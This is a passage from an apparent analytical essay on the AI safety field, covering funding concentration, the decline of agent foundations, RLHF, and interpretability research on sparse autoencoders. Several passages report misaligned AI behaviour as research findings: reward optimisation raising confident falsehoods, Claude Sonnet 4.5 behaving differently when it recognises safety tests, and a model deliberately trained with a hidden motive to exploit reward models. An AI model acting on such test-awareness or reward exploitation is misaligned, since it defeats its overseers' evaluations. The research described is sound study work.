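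The main defence of this system is speed. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, points out that even the fastest conferences take about three months, by which time the models may have changed. Hiring within a close network is also faster, because recruiters do not have to check the backgrounds of people they already know. Peer review in computer science has also deteriorated, and some overworked reviewers hand the job to chatbots. Mainstream machine-learning researchers post papers before review for many of the same reasons.

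Speed is a good reason to publish before review, but not to skip review altogether, because a group can post its results today and send them to outsiders afterwards. Speed also doesn't justify the first reason Krueger heard. If a researcher wants only colleagues to read a paper, nobody with different training will notice an assumption they all share.

Forum comments provide quick and often detailed criticism, but checking by people outside the original team seems to be missing. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* examined ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its main result. With a sample of ten, the true share of papers citing such a check could still be as high as 28%. The author did all the coding himself and reported no comparison with ordinary machine-learning papers, which may do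 little better. Nine of the ten papers discussed their limitations in some depth, so their authors were not hiding known weaknesses.

The network may also be less closed than its critics suggest. *A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, a sociological study presented in 2026, mapped who writes papers with whom in a selected set of AI safety publications and found that researchers with experience of both universities and companies connect the two. They can bring in outside criticism, but they can also carry a company's preferred methods into universities.

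### New wealth from AI companies

Anthropic priced its initial public offering at $83 a share on 18 November, and trading began the next day (Anthropic, 2026). The offering valued the company at about $1.5 trillion and made many of its employees rich. It could also give AI safety more donors than the field has ever had.

Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, describes three sources of charitable money, all of which rise and fall with the share price:

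- Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund holds 5% of the company's shares, worth about $74 billion on 23 November. The company owns the fund and has not said when it will start giving the money away.
- About half of Anthropic's staff take part in a scheme to donate shares, and the company adds up to three shares for each one they pledge. At the same price, the pledges and matching shares would be worth about $70 billion.
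- The seven founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their shares. Together the pledges were worth $112 billion at the offering price, but they are not legally binding.

Little of this money is available yet. Most employees must wait up to 180 days before they can sell their shares, and the founders must wait up to a year to sell some of theirs. Much of the money will go to causes other than AI safety. Pollard found charities for global health and animal welfare preparing for donations, and Anthropic has said its fund could directly pay groups of people affected by AI. Even so, 1% of the first two sources would be about $1.4 billion, or more than three quarters of what Manifund's thirteen funders expect to give to AI safety in 2026.

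The effect on concentration depends on who chooses the grants. Suppose Anthropic's staff and founders added $1 billion to the 2026 figures. If ten donors each gave $100 million and chose their own grants, the index would fall from 0.33 to 0.15. If a single new fund gave all of it, the index would fall to 0.26. If all the donors followed Coefficient's advice, an index based on who directed the money would rise to 0.51, almost as high as in 2025.

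Ten donors deciding separately could still make similar choices. People who work at Anthropic have mostly accepted its view that a company can make AI safer by building advanced models itself, so they seem less likely than other donors to fund campaigns to halt that work. They also have a financial reason not to fund them, since strict limits on AI could reduce the value of the shares they still hold. The founders could still have this interest after making their donations. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, explains that a founder could give away 98% of their shares and still help control the company's votes.

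The same concern applies to the OpenAI Foundation, whose wealth depends on OpenAI and whose AI resilience team works under one of the company's founders. Together, these two companies could provide most new money for research into whether their own products are safe.

Donors can reduce the conflict. Moskovitz and Tuna, who invested early in Anthropic, moved their stake into a non-profit so that they would not profit personally. Coefficient says that when it invests in AI companies, it now donates the shares to a malaria charity by default, which keeps its AI policy grants independent of those companies' value. Astralis accepts no money from major AI companies or their employees, yet it planned to give about $100 million in 2026. These measures address financial interests, but donors' beliefs about which research is promising will still reflect where they worked and whom they trust.

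Some existing donors hold different views. Jaan Tallinn, the main backer of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, supports speed limits on AI development, certification of data centres and off-switches. But the $34 million he is giving through the fund's main 2026 round is less than 2% of the total Manifund expects for the year.

### Where the dependence could become lock-in

Open Philanthropy gained its early lead largely because it was interested in a problem that other donors ignored. It did not outcompete better funders, and researchers in 2015 could hardly have turned down the only large donor available. Their initial dependence on it was therefore not a remediable error.

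A better candidate is Open Philanthropy's slow spending in 2024, when its technical grants were well below their peak. It later wrote that it had spent too slowly, partly because it struggled to hire senior staff. Hazell reports that its technical safety team then tripled in size and increased its grants from $40 million to more than $140 million, with about the same benefit per dollar. If so, good proposals had gone unfunded for lack of people to assess them. But the estimate of benefit per dollar comes from the funder itself, and it will take years to find out what the extra grants achieved.

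Coefficient Giving has since made growth a priority. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that it made most of its catastrophic-risk grants over $20 million in 2026. Its largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million to Resolution. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* names Coefficient as its only funder for now, though Resolution hopes to find others once it has results. Resolution will give some of the money to outside researchers. Grants like this can let a large funder start ambitious work quickly, but each one creates another organisation that depends on that funder.

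Money itself has no increasing returns for the field, because a second donor can start at any time and does not have to match the first one's choices. Advice about where to give does have increasing returns, because an adviser that has assessed hundreds of proposals knows more about the next one, has met more of the applicants and can show new donors a longer record. Those donors bring more proposals, which add to its knowledge. Coefficient already has the largest staff in the field, and in October 2026 it appointed a director to expand its service for major philanthropists. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, has said that he does not expect it to become overwhelmingly dominant.

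New donors will probably choose advisers around the time they can first sell their shares. Most of Anthropic's staff will be able to do so by mid-May 2027. Funders who want rival sources of advice would need to pay for them before then.

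## From theories of ideal agents to training from human feedback

Agent foundations, the first technical agenda in AI safety, lost its central place within about ten years, even though it had a dedicated organisation, a close community and willing donors. It is mathematical research on idealised reasoning agents, without reference to a particular kind of AI system. Most technical safety researchers now study large neural networks. AI companies turn these networks into usable assistants partly through training from human feedback, a method that safety researchers helped develop.

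The field was able to leave its first paradigm, which suggests that lock-in was weak. But few people depended on that paradigm, and its replacement may be tied to the companies' systems and methods, which would make it much harder to leave.

### What agent foundations sought

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, led the work on agent foundations. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. According to MIRI's January 2024 account of its history, Yudkowsky came to think this was completely wrong, and around 2003 the organisation turned to making such AI safe. It spent roughly 2006 to 2012 building communities concerned with existential risk, and made agent foundations its focus in 2013.

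At that time nobody knew what kind of system would first match human intelligence, so MIRI looked for problems that would arise under any design. In 2015, Nate Soares of MIRI posed the question that guided this work, asking what researchers would still be unable to solve "even if the challenge were far simpler". Richard Ngo, a former DeepMind and OpenAI researcher, quotes him in the critical history *What just happened?* (2026).

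One such problem is how an agent should choose when exact copies of it exist, as could easily happen with software. Suppose two identical programs must each decide, without communicating, whether to cooperate. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both refuse. If only one refuses, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Under causal decision theory, a standard account of rational choice, both programs refuse, because refusing earns more whatever the other program does. Each then gets 1 point. But identical programs with identical inputs always make the same choice, so they can only get 3 points each or 1 point each. Researchers in agent foundations wanted a general rule of choice that would lead both programs to cooperate.

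They also studied uncertainty about mathematics. In standard probability theory, an ideal reasoner already knows everything that follows from its beliefs. A real computer has to calculate a distant digit of pi, and until it does, it should give each of the ten possible digits a probability of about 10%. In 2016 MIRI researchers published logical induction, a procedure that assigns probabilities of this kind and improves them as it calculates for longer.

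Neither result makes an existing AI system safer, and MIRI did not expect either to. In a 2018 dialogue, Yudkowsky warned readers against looking for direct links between the research and its applications. He thought researchers were still too confused about intelligent agents to know what a safe one would require.

Donors had reason to fund this work because few other technical groups were working on the problem, and because research that did not depend on one AI design would keep its value if designs changed. Open Philanthropy had doubts about the agenda, but in 2017 it awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years, partly because an outside machine learning researcher had praised logical induction.

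### How it lost its central place

MIRI itself was among the first to shift its effort. From 2017 it concentrated on new research that involved much more engineering, and in 2018 it announced that it would keep new results private by default, because publishing them might speed up the development of dangerous AI. Ngo credits MIRI with putting this concern ahead of prestige. But secrecy also kept outsiders from learning from the new work or building on it, and an agenda needs to let people do both if it is to attract them.

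In December 2020 Soares wrote that the research push begun in 2017 had "largely failed", since neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. He was referring to the newer engineering work, not agent foundations. MIRI kept its agent foundations team at the same size over the next two years but did not try to expand it.

In its January 2024 statement, MIRI put policy and communications ahead of research. MIRI now thought it very unlikely that anyone would solve alignment in time. When polled in autumn 2023, most of its researchers expected AI with general human-level abilities within ten years. The public and policymakers had also responded to warnings about extinction better than MIRI had expected, which made an international agreement to halt development seem more achievable. Lisa Thiergart of MIRI dissented in a footnote, arguing that research was still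 what the organization could do best in the longer term.

MIRI then closed the team. In August, Abram Demski (2024) wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that he had been out of work for just over a month and had not yet found a grant. Later that year, a member of MIRI's communications staff said in reply to a forum post by Roko that MIRI still did some alignment research, "though much less than before".

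MIRI's departure from agent foundations is poor evidence for training from human feedback. MIRI did not leave for a better technical method, and it still thought that most alignment research avoided the hardest problems or assumed them away. In the discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, one employee called the agent foundations team "a slam dunk at the time" and said that many of its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency. That is an insider's personal opinion, but it shows that the work still had defenders after the team had gone.

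In the 2026 dataset of events in the field's history, foundations and strategy, a category that includes agent foundations, made up 67% of events from 2005 to 2013 and 6% from 2024 to 2026. The first period contains only nine events, so the category had about six events in those nine years and roughly five in the last two and a half. Its share fell mainly because other kinds of research grew faster.

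The case can show only a limited amount about lock-in, because agent foundations had few researchers, no commercial users and little shared software, so the field had very little to give up. Newcomers chose other work, as they can in Arthur's model while an option's lead is small. The people who had invested most in the old agenda mostly did not switch to the new one. MIRI turned to policy, and Demski looked for money to continue his research.

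People can also move in the opposite direction. Ngo worked on neural networks at two leading companies. He now works on agent foundations and mentors trainees in the field. Paul Christiano, an influential alignment researcher, had urged others to prepare for "prosaic" AI, meaning advanced AI built without fundamentally new ideas about intelligence. In the 2010s, many people took this as a reason to stop trying to understand intelligence in general. Ngo thinks they were wrong to see the two as alternatives, because such an understanding might be just what researchers need to align a neural network that its builders don't understand.

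### Training from human feedback, step by step

A programmer can easily write a rule that scores a game of chess, but nobody can write a formula for a helpful answer. People can usually say which of two answers they prefer, though, and training from human feedback (also called RLHF, for reinforcement learning from human feedback) turns those preferences into a score:

1. A language model that has already learned to predict text writes two or more answers to the same request.
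2. People read the answers and choose the one they prefer. They do this for many thousands of requests.
3. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices by giving each answer a score.
4. Software adjusts the language model so that its answers get higher scores, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

In the third step, the usual formula for the probability that people prefer answer $A$ to answer $B$ is

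$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}},$$

where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the two scores. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives 73%. Training the reward model means finding scores that make people's actual choices as probable as possible.

The fourth step looks for a model $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(y)\big] - \beta\, D(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0).$$

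Here $r(y)$ is the score of answer $y$, $D$ measures how far the new model's answers have moved from those of the original model, $\pi_0$, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. The best solution gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$, so a smaller $\beta$ lets the scores change the model more.

Suppose a model answers a question correctly 80% of the time and gives a confident but false answer 20% of the time. The people comparing the answers can't check the facts and tend to prefer the confident one, so the reward model scores it one point higher. Training raises the share of false answers from 20% to about 40% with $\beta = 1$, and to 93% with $\beta = 0.25$. In both cases the average score rises while the model becomes less truthful.

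### From a research problem to a commercial product

In 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* listed oversight as one of its five problems. The next year, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for learning from human comparisons. They used about 900 human judgments to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, without anyone writing a formula for a good one.

Christiano regarded this as a first step toward developing more ambitious schemes in which AI systems would help people judge work they could not judge alone. Any such scheme would also have to learn from scarce human judgments. An early trial with language models in 2017 did not look promising enough to expand. A team started by his OpenAI colleague Geoffrey Irving got the method working on language models by 2019, and a 2020 paper applied it to summarizing text.

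The 2020 paper also measured how the summaries got worse when training optimized too hard against the reward model. According to one reply to Ngo's essay, Yudkowsky was pleased that the researchers had foreseen and measured this failure. Ngo called this approval surprising and said it made him more willing to see the work as a reasonable bet at the time.

By 2022, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) was making products better. OpenAI reported that people preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of a GPT-3 model with more than 100 times as many parameters. The comparison probably overstates the benefit because, as METR founder Beth Barnes pointed out, the training had fitted InstructGPT to the tastes of the people who judged it. ChatGPT followed in November 2022. DeepMind and Anthropic also used human feedback to train their early assistants. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind,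 later said, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot."

The number of research papers on training from human feedback grew after the products came out. The dataset of events in the field's history also includes counts of papers on arXiv, a website where researchers post their work, based on searches for terms associated with each topic. The count for training from human feedback rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025, a 71-fold increase.

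The count is good evidence that the topic became common in machine learning research. It cannot show how many of those papers tried to make AI safer, because a search also finds papers that improve a chatbot's style, criticise the method or mention it in passing. The count also depends partly on which name researchers used. The dataset has no event for reward modelling after 2017, though papers on the idea continued under the newer label. The choice of search term can change such counts a great deal. The dataset's author first searched for "interpretability", but had to switch to narrower terms because the results included so much general machine learning.

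*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* used a more careful count. It filtered 102,329 conference papers with 216 keywords, then had a language model check whether each match really concerned safety or ethics, which left 6,442 papers. A similar check on the 1,777 papers would help show how much of the growth was in safety research, though a paper's stated purpose could still differ from its effect.

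### Known weaknesses and newer methods

Evaluators can only reward what they notice. They may prefer an answer that flatters them or sounds right over a correct one, and this danger grows as models take on work that evaluators can't check. Evaluators also disagree, and training can erase the minority's view. If 60% of them prefer one of two styles of answer, the reward model scores that style about 0.4 points higher. With $\beta = 0.1$, a model that began by using both styles equally would end up using the majority's style 98% of the time.

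The reward model can also score answers inaccurately when they are unlike those that people compared, and training then steers the language model toward answers that were scored too high. Even with a perfect reward model, a language model that behaves well on the training examples may behave differently in a new situation.

Developers have responded by changing where the judgments come from. In 2022 Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI, in which a model uses a written list of principles to criticise and revise its own answers, and then to choose between pairs of answers. In the original version, these choices replaced human judgments about harm, while people still compared answers for helpfulness. OpenAI later trained models to reason about its written safety rules before answering.

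Developers also train models to reason through problems that software can check, so no one has to compare two answers. The model writes out its working on a mathematics or programming task and gets a reward if the final answer is correct or the program passes its tests.

| Method | Source of the judgment | What it keeps from the original method |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People compare answers | All four steps |
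| AI feedback with written principles | A model compares answers using rules that people wrote | The reward model and training against its scores |
| Training on tasks that software can mark | A program checks the result | Training against a score |

These methods extend training from human feedback more than they replace it. Human comparisons now matter somewhat less, especially in mathematics and programming, but software cannot grade advice or decide whether a refusal was reasonable. Developers still need those judgments from people, or from models that people have instructed. In every case, they adjust a large neural network to raise a score, so they still risk rewarding the wrong thing.

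The main advantage of AI feedback is that a model can compare far more answers than people can, but it may share the blind spots of the model it is judging. Ngo suspects that Anthropic now uses AI help so widely that it could not reliably tell whether its models were deceiving it. This is his impression, and he offers no measurements. The difficulty is real, though, because checking the AI judges would take some of the human effort they were meant to save.

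### Tied to the companies' systems

Ngo argues that safety researchers' interest in feedback led them to build the systems they were worried about. Weak language models could not follow instructions well enough to make feedback useful, so the researchers had a reason to want stronger ones. Irving recalled that his team struggled with this for a while, then decided to "just make the language models stronger". Dario Amodei, who then led OpenAI's safety team and later co-founded Anthropic, gave a similar reason for building larger models there.

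The approach then spread as people changed jobs. DeepMind's leaders had favoured training agents in virtual worlds until Irving arrived from OpenAI and pressed the case for language. In 2020 he helped start DeepMind's first large language model, and he later led the training of a version with human feedback. Each success gave the next researcher more reason to work this way. Better assistants brought in customers, and the companies could then offer safety researchers high salaries and access to the strongest models.

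As with the Navy's reactor, the first large customer had its own needs. A company selling an assistant needs answers that people like, which is only part of what a safety researcher needs from a method for controlling systems more capable than people. Ngo says that the more ambitious oversight schemes, which had justified the early work on feedback, mostly never arrived. In the opening essay of his series, quoted in *Did the alignment community underestimate its power*, he also accuses the community of giving up clarity to fit in with how machine learning researchers describe AI.

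Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's research on overseeing work that people find hard to check, disagreed in a reply. He thinks researchers were right to try the simple method first. If they had started with debate, in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge, they could not have told whether any improvement came from the debate or just from the human judgments. He also expects almost any progress in alignment to make AI more useful, so he doesn't see commercial value as a sign that the research went wrong.

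They disagree largely about what would have happened otherwise. Christiano thinks ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had trained it only to imitate good conversations, and guesses that his own work brought powerful AI forward by a few days. Oliver Habryka, who helps run LessWrong, guesses that ChatGPT had the effect of about $10 billion in extra investment, and gives human feedback most of the credit. Ngo sides with Habryka and cites the InstructGPT result. Nobody has good evidence for either figure. But if the method was as valuable as Habryka believes, companies had a strong reason to develop it themselves, so safety researchers may have affected when it was used more than whether it was used.

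The dependence on companies is easier to show. Marks says he publishes less than he used to because some of his results involve private details of how Anthropic trains its models, and others would make models more commercially valuable. To release those, he would have to argue against colleagues who care more about winning the race. He reports these drawbacks while defending his work. He also recommends working at several outside research groups, which suggests he doesn't think safety research has to happen inside a company.

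Refusing to contribute to the race also has drawbacks. Jan Kulveit, whose research group in Prague studies how AI systems and people interact, replied that in early 2023 his group had noticed several easy ways to make language models more capable. It didn't pursue them and worked on theory instead. He said nobody gives credit for steps not taken, and the group had trouble keeping staff and raising money until 2026, when its funding increased. One group's experience can't show how common these problems are, but such problems can keep researchers in the dominant approach.

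Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 to work on theory, and Irving moved from DeepMind to Britain's AI Security Institute. Companies can't abandon their approach as easily as individual researchers can, because a company that stopped training its assistant to suit users would lose customers to those that continued. But a company could replace human judgments with AI ones and keep its product, and several have partly done so. The field is therefore tied less to human feedback than to large language models and the few companies that own the best ones.

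Some of this dependence is reasonable. MIRI reported in 2024 that some of its staff had come to think, because of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, that dangerous AI might need few or no further advances in algorithms. If the most dangerous systems will be large neural networks, safety researchers need to study them, and a field that ignored them to stay independent would probably be less useful.

The danger is that safety methods may depend on features of AI systems that developers could change. Learning from comparisons has already transferred from one kind of system to another: researchers used it on simulated robots before they applied it to language models. Other safeguards may not transfer so well. Marks considers it fortunate that today's models write out much of their reasoning in ordinary language, which people can monitor. If a company found a more efficient way for models to reason without words,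 it would have a commercial reason to adopt it, and safety methods that rely on reading those words would then stop working.

Researchers in 2017 could hardly have known how valuable training from human feedback would be to companies, so adopting it was at worst a regrettable choice. Letting the theory team break up in 2024 was more likely a remediable error. By then the weaknesses of human feedback were well known, and a donor could have kept the theorists together for a small fraction of what the field was spending on evaluations. It is uncertain whether their work would have succeeded, and the field could not find out without researchers to pursue it.

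## Interpretability and the retreat from sparse autoencoders

MIRI's agent foundations team broke up after MIRI lost confidence in its technical research. An interpretability team at Google DeepMind also lost confidence in its main line of work, but it stayed together and moved to related problems. The team had spent much of 2024 working on sparse autoencoders, then the most popular technique in interpretability. In March 2025 it published a test in which a much simpler method outperformed them, and announced that it was giving them lower priority.

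### How a sparse autoencoder works

A language model turns each word into a long list of numbers, called activations, which it recalculates at every layer. Researchers want to know what concepts these numbers represent. Studying them one at a time rarely helps, because each number tends to help represent many unrelated concepts.

Sparse autoencoders rest on the idea that a model knows a huge number of concepts but needs only a few of them for any given word. Researchers build and use one in five steps:

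1. They run a large amount of text through the model and record its activations, $x$, at one layer.
2. A small network called the encoder converts each $x$ into a much longer list, $z$, whose entries are called features. For any one word, nearly all of them are zero.
3. A decoder tries to rebuild $x$ from the features that are not zero. Each feature $i$ has its own fixed list of numbers, $d_i$, and these lists together form the dictionary.
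4. Training adjusts the encoder and the dictionary to bring the rebuilt activations, $\hat{x}$, close to the originals.
5. Researchers, or another language model, read the passages that activate a feature most strongly and suggest a meaning for it. They then check whether that meaning predicts when the feature is active in new text.

One common version of the fourth step minimises

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i, \qquad \text{where } \hat{x} = b + \sum_i z_i d_i \text{ and } z_i \ge 0.$$

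The first term penalises errors in rebuilding the activations, and the second penalises the use of features. The number $\lambda$ sets the balance between them, and $b$ is a constant.

Suppose the activations are two numbers, (3, 4), $b$ is zero, and the dictionary contains "dog" (1, 0), "French" (0, 1) and "question" (0.6, 0.8). The decoder can rebuild the activations exactly from 3 units of "dog" and 4 of "French", with a penalty of $7\lambda$, or from 5 units of "question", with a penalty of $5\lambda$. Training therefore favours "question", even if the text was a French statement about a dog. An autoencoder can thus reconstruct the activations perfectly without finding the concepts the model is using.

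Many features do seem to have clear meanings. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature that Anthropic discovered. By turning it up, Anthropic made a chatbot that mentioned the bridge in all its answers. Results like this raised hopes of a complete and accurate list of everything a model represents.

### What built up around the technique

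Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours wrote in 2025 that this branch of interpretability had grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. The dataset of events in the field's history records 69 papers on it in 2021 and 657 in 2025. That count is a poor measure of research on sparse autoencoders because the search terms also cover probing, the simpler method that outperformed them in DeepMind's test.

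Free tools made the technique easy to adopt. In 2024 DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a set of trained autoencoders for its Gemma 2 models. Researchers could load such autoencoders with the shared software library SAELens and look up features on the public website Neuronpedia. The ARENA training course based exercises on Gemma Scope, mentors in the MATS programme supervised projects on sparse autoencoders, and founders started interpretability companies such as Goodfire.

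Most of this made it easier to start using sparse autoencoders but not much harder to stop. Researchers train each autoencoder for one layer of one model, so they need new ones when they move to a newer model and lose little by abandoning the old ones. Skill in reading and changing activations carries over to other methods, as does some of the infrastructure. Neuronpedia, for example, now also offers Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in words. Course exercises and half-finished projects take more effort to replace. Switching was probably hardest for people who had built a reputation or a product on the technique.

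### DeepMind's test

The DeepMind team had been judging autoencoders by how accurately they rebuilt activations with a given number of features, but it did not know how useful a better score was. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore chose the practical task of detecting whether a user was asking a chatbot for something harmful. Some of the requests included jailbreaks.

They compared autoencoders with a linear probe, one of the simplest tools available. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results:

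$$s = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_Dx_D.$$

Researchers fit the weights to examples labelled harmful or harmless, and a high total marks a request as harmful. The autoencoder version did the same with 1 to 50 of the features in $z$.

The team expected the autoencoder to do better on unfamiliar prompts. A probe that weighs every activation can pick up accidental differences between the harmful and harmless examples, but one that relies on a few meaningful features should capture the concept itself.

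Smith and colleagues trained probes on a chat version of Gemma 2 using 4,046 prompts, then ran the final test on 3,850 unfamiliar ones. The unfamiliar prompts came from different collections and used different jailbreaks. They also included harmless requests that looked harmful, such as an instruction to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters. The scores below are the probability that a probe ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

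| Method | Familiar prompts | Unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the activations | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| Linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction | 0.002 lower | 0.048 lower |
| Probe on about 20 features | Nearly perfect | Distinctly worse than the linear probe |
| Probe on one feature | Much worse than the linear probe | Usually worse, though the best came close |

The linear probe misranked about one in 1,000 unfamiliar pairs, but nearly 50 in 1,000 when it used an autoencoder's reconstruction. Training the autoencoders further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap between the two approaches.

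Sparse autoencoders did help the team find accidental clues in the data. While inspecting features, the team noticed one that responded to question marks, and realised that only the harmless examples contained questions. It removed this clue and others before the final comparison, which probably made the linear probe look better than it would have without the autoencoder.

### Was it a fair test?

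Sam Marks of Anthropic thought DeepMind had tested the wrong thing, because even an autoencoder that split activations perfectly into human concepts might not produce better probes on unfamiliar data. Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, replied that he would have been satisfied if the autoencoder probes had done almost as well as the best alternative, but that a large gap suggested the autoencoders had failed to find the right concepts. Marks seems right about the probes that used a few features, because "harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of concepts that the model uses. His objection is weaker for the probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction. That probe could use everything the autoencoder had kept, so its lower score means the autoencoder had lost useful information.

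Nanda said the decision also rested on other failures. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared probes on 113 tasks, such as deciding whether a name belonged to a basketball player, and included conditions that might favour autoencoders, such as scarce data and wrong labels. Autoencoders outperformed simpler methods on some tasks, but adding them to a set of those methods brought no consistent gain. The study was not fully independent of DeepMind's, since Nanda and Rajamanoharan worked on both. In separate research on 500 concepts, summarised by Peng and colleagues, Wu and colleagues found that instructing a model to mention a concept worked better than turning up the matching feature.

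Smith and colleagues concluded that sparse autoencoders were unlikely to transform interpretability and suspected that the field had invested too much in them, though they did not call the technique useless. They planned to study how training changes a model and to examine models deliberately trained to deceive.

### A more practical programme, and its critics

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, describes a broader change by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which had given up trying to fully reverse-engineer neural networks. The team argues that researchers should instead pick a task that stands in for a real safety problem, try the simplest methods first, and invent new ones only when those fail. It aims to find out within two weeks whether an idea shows promise.

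Its main example came from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behaviour on a set of safety tests, partly because it recognised them as tests. Anthropic's researchers compared the model's activations on a pair of prompts to find a direction linked to this recognition. When they subtracted that direction, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. Sparse autoencoders had not produced a better direction, despite the work that had gone into them.

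Richard Ngo objected that asking how research will pay off steers people away from important discoveries, since Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted the uses of theirs. Rohin Shah of DeepMind answered that most progress comes from incremental work. The team agreed that part of the field should follow its curiosity, but thought researchers already did too much of this because they enjoy it.

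Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, defended the original goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He argues that a method is more likely to keep working on future AI systems if people understand why it works. He also points to progress since 2022, when researchers needed more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, to explain one simple behaviour. OpenAI can now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But it did so in small models built to be easy to understand, and Gao concedes that every existing technique still scores zero on the strictest measures.

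*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* raises a different worry, that researchers who test for usefulness will keep whatever beats simple methods and discard work that improves understanding. This is a real risk, because neural networks themselves needed years of support while their scores were unimpressive. But it doesn't justify judging autoencoders by reconstruction accuracy, as researchers had been doing, because that measured neither usefulness nor understanding.

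### Detection and discovery

Peng and colleagues defend sparse autoencoders by arguing that the failures came from tasks in which the researcher already knew the concept and wanted to detect or change it. They expect autoencoders to do better when the researcher doesn't know what to look for, as in asking which qualities of a headline attract readers or what a model is planning as it writes a poem. A linear probe needs labelled examples of a concept, so it can't be used to find one that nobody has thought of.

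DeepMind's experience with the question marks supports this defence, and the team now calls autoencoders a powerful tool for discovery. But autoencoders need to be compared with simpler methods for this use too, since Kantamneni and colleagues found that such methods could also reveal accidental clues in a dataset.

Research in 2026 has made the case for using sparse autoencoders for discovery look weaker. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to audit a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 and find its hidden motive. Anthropic had trained the model to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, which gave it odd habits such as adding chocolate to recipes. Anthropic reports that agents with natural language autoencoders found the motive 12% to 15% of the time without seeing the training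 data. Agents without them found it less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. Sparse autoencoders revealed individual habits but not the motive that connected them.

The comparison may have favoured the new method. Its builders started from a copy of the model under investigation, which already contained knowledge of the motive, and trained both kinds of autoencoder only on ordinary text. In an earlier study, agents had succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model. The new method also takes a lot of computation, since it generates hundreds of tokens for every set of activations. When agents could search the documents from the first stage of the model's training, an ordinary text search did well and the new method added nothing.

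Other researchers tested whether sparse autoencoders find the right features, using artificial data whose true features they knew. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) found that three of four leading designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, although they accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. But settings matter a great deal. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) describes another experiment in which one design recovered 98.4% of the features when it could use 20 at a time, but 23.4% when it could use 50. Researchers don't know the true features of a real language model, so they can't check which setting is right.

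### Choosing the comparison

The simple method in such a comparison is called a baseline, and the choice of baseline can decide the result. Lamsiyah and colleagues give the example of text classification, where sparse autoencoders looked good against a probe that read only the activations for the last word but lost much of their advantage against one that could use the whole text. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and Engels recall that promising results kept disappearing once they had tried hard to find a strong baseline, which they found discouraging "because we really wanted SAEs to win".

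A reviewer or funder could therefore ask applicants which simple method they tried, how much effort they put into it, and whether it had access to the same information as the new method. A fair comparison also has to use the same settings for both methods. In one test of methods for making a model answer in a chosen language, a simple change to the activations scored 84.5 and a sparse autoencoder scored 42.3. But the two methods acted on different layers, so Lamsiyah and colleagues do not attribute the whole gap to the autoencoder.

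A weak result against a baseline should count most when someone proposes to use a technique now. It should count less when the technique is in its first months, because its competitor may have had years of refinement, as light water reactors did.

### Did others follow?

Many researchers kept working on sparse autoencoders after DeepMind's decision. Lamsiyah and colleagues reviewed 138 studies of sparse autoencoders in language processing, many of them from 2026. Anthropic still gives its auditing agents sparse autoencoders along with newer tools. A research plan from Oxford, *Automated interp Research Agenda* (2026), cites the technique's limits as one possible reason to study models through ordinary language instead. Goodfire now describes its aim as steering how models learn, which doesn't commit it to any one technique.

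DeepMind even made it easier for other groups to keep working on sparse autoencoders. In December 2025 it released a second set of autoencoders and related tools, covering every layer of ten Gemma 3 models. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), the company stored about 110 petabytes of data for the project and believed it was the largest open release of interpretability tools by any AI laboratory. In the technical paper *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) explain that they were responding to a "surge of recent work" with sparse autoencoders. The technique's popularity thus led a team that had already decided to work on other things to invest in it again. This is a form of increasing returns, but it also protects against the trap in Cowan's model, because other groups will keep learning about the option that DeepMind set aside.

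### Why DeepMind's team could change course

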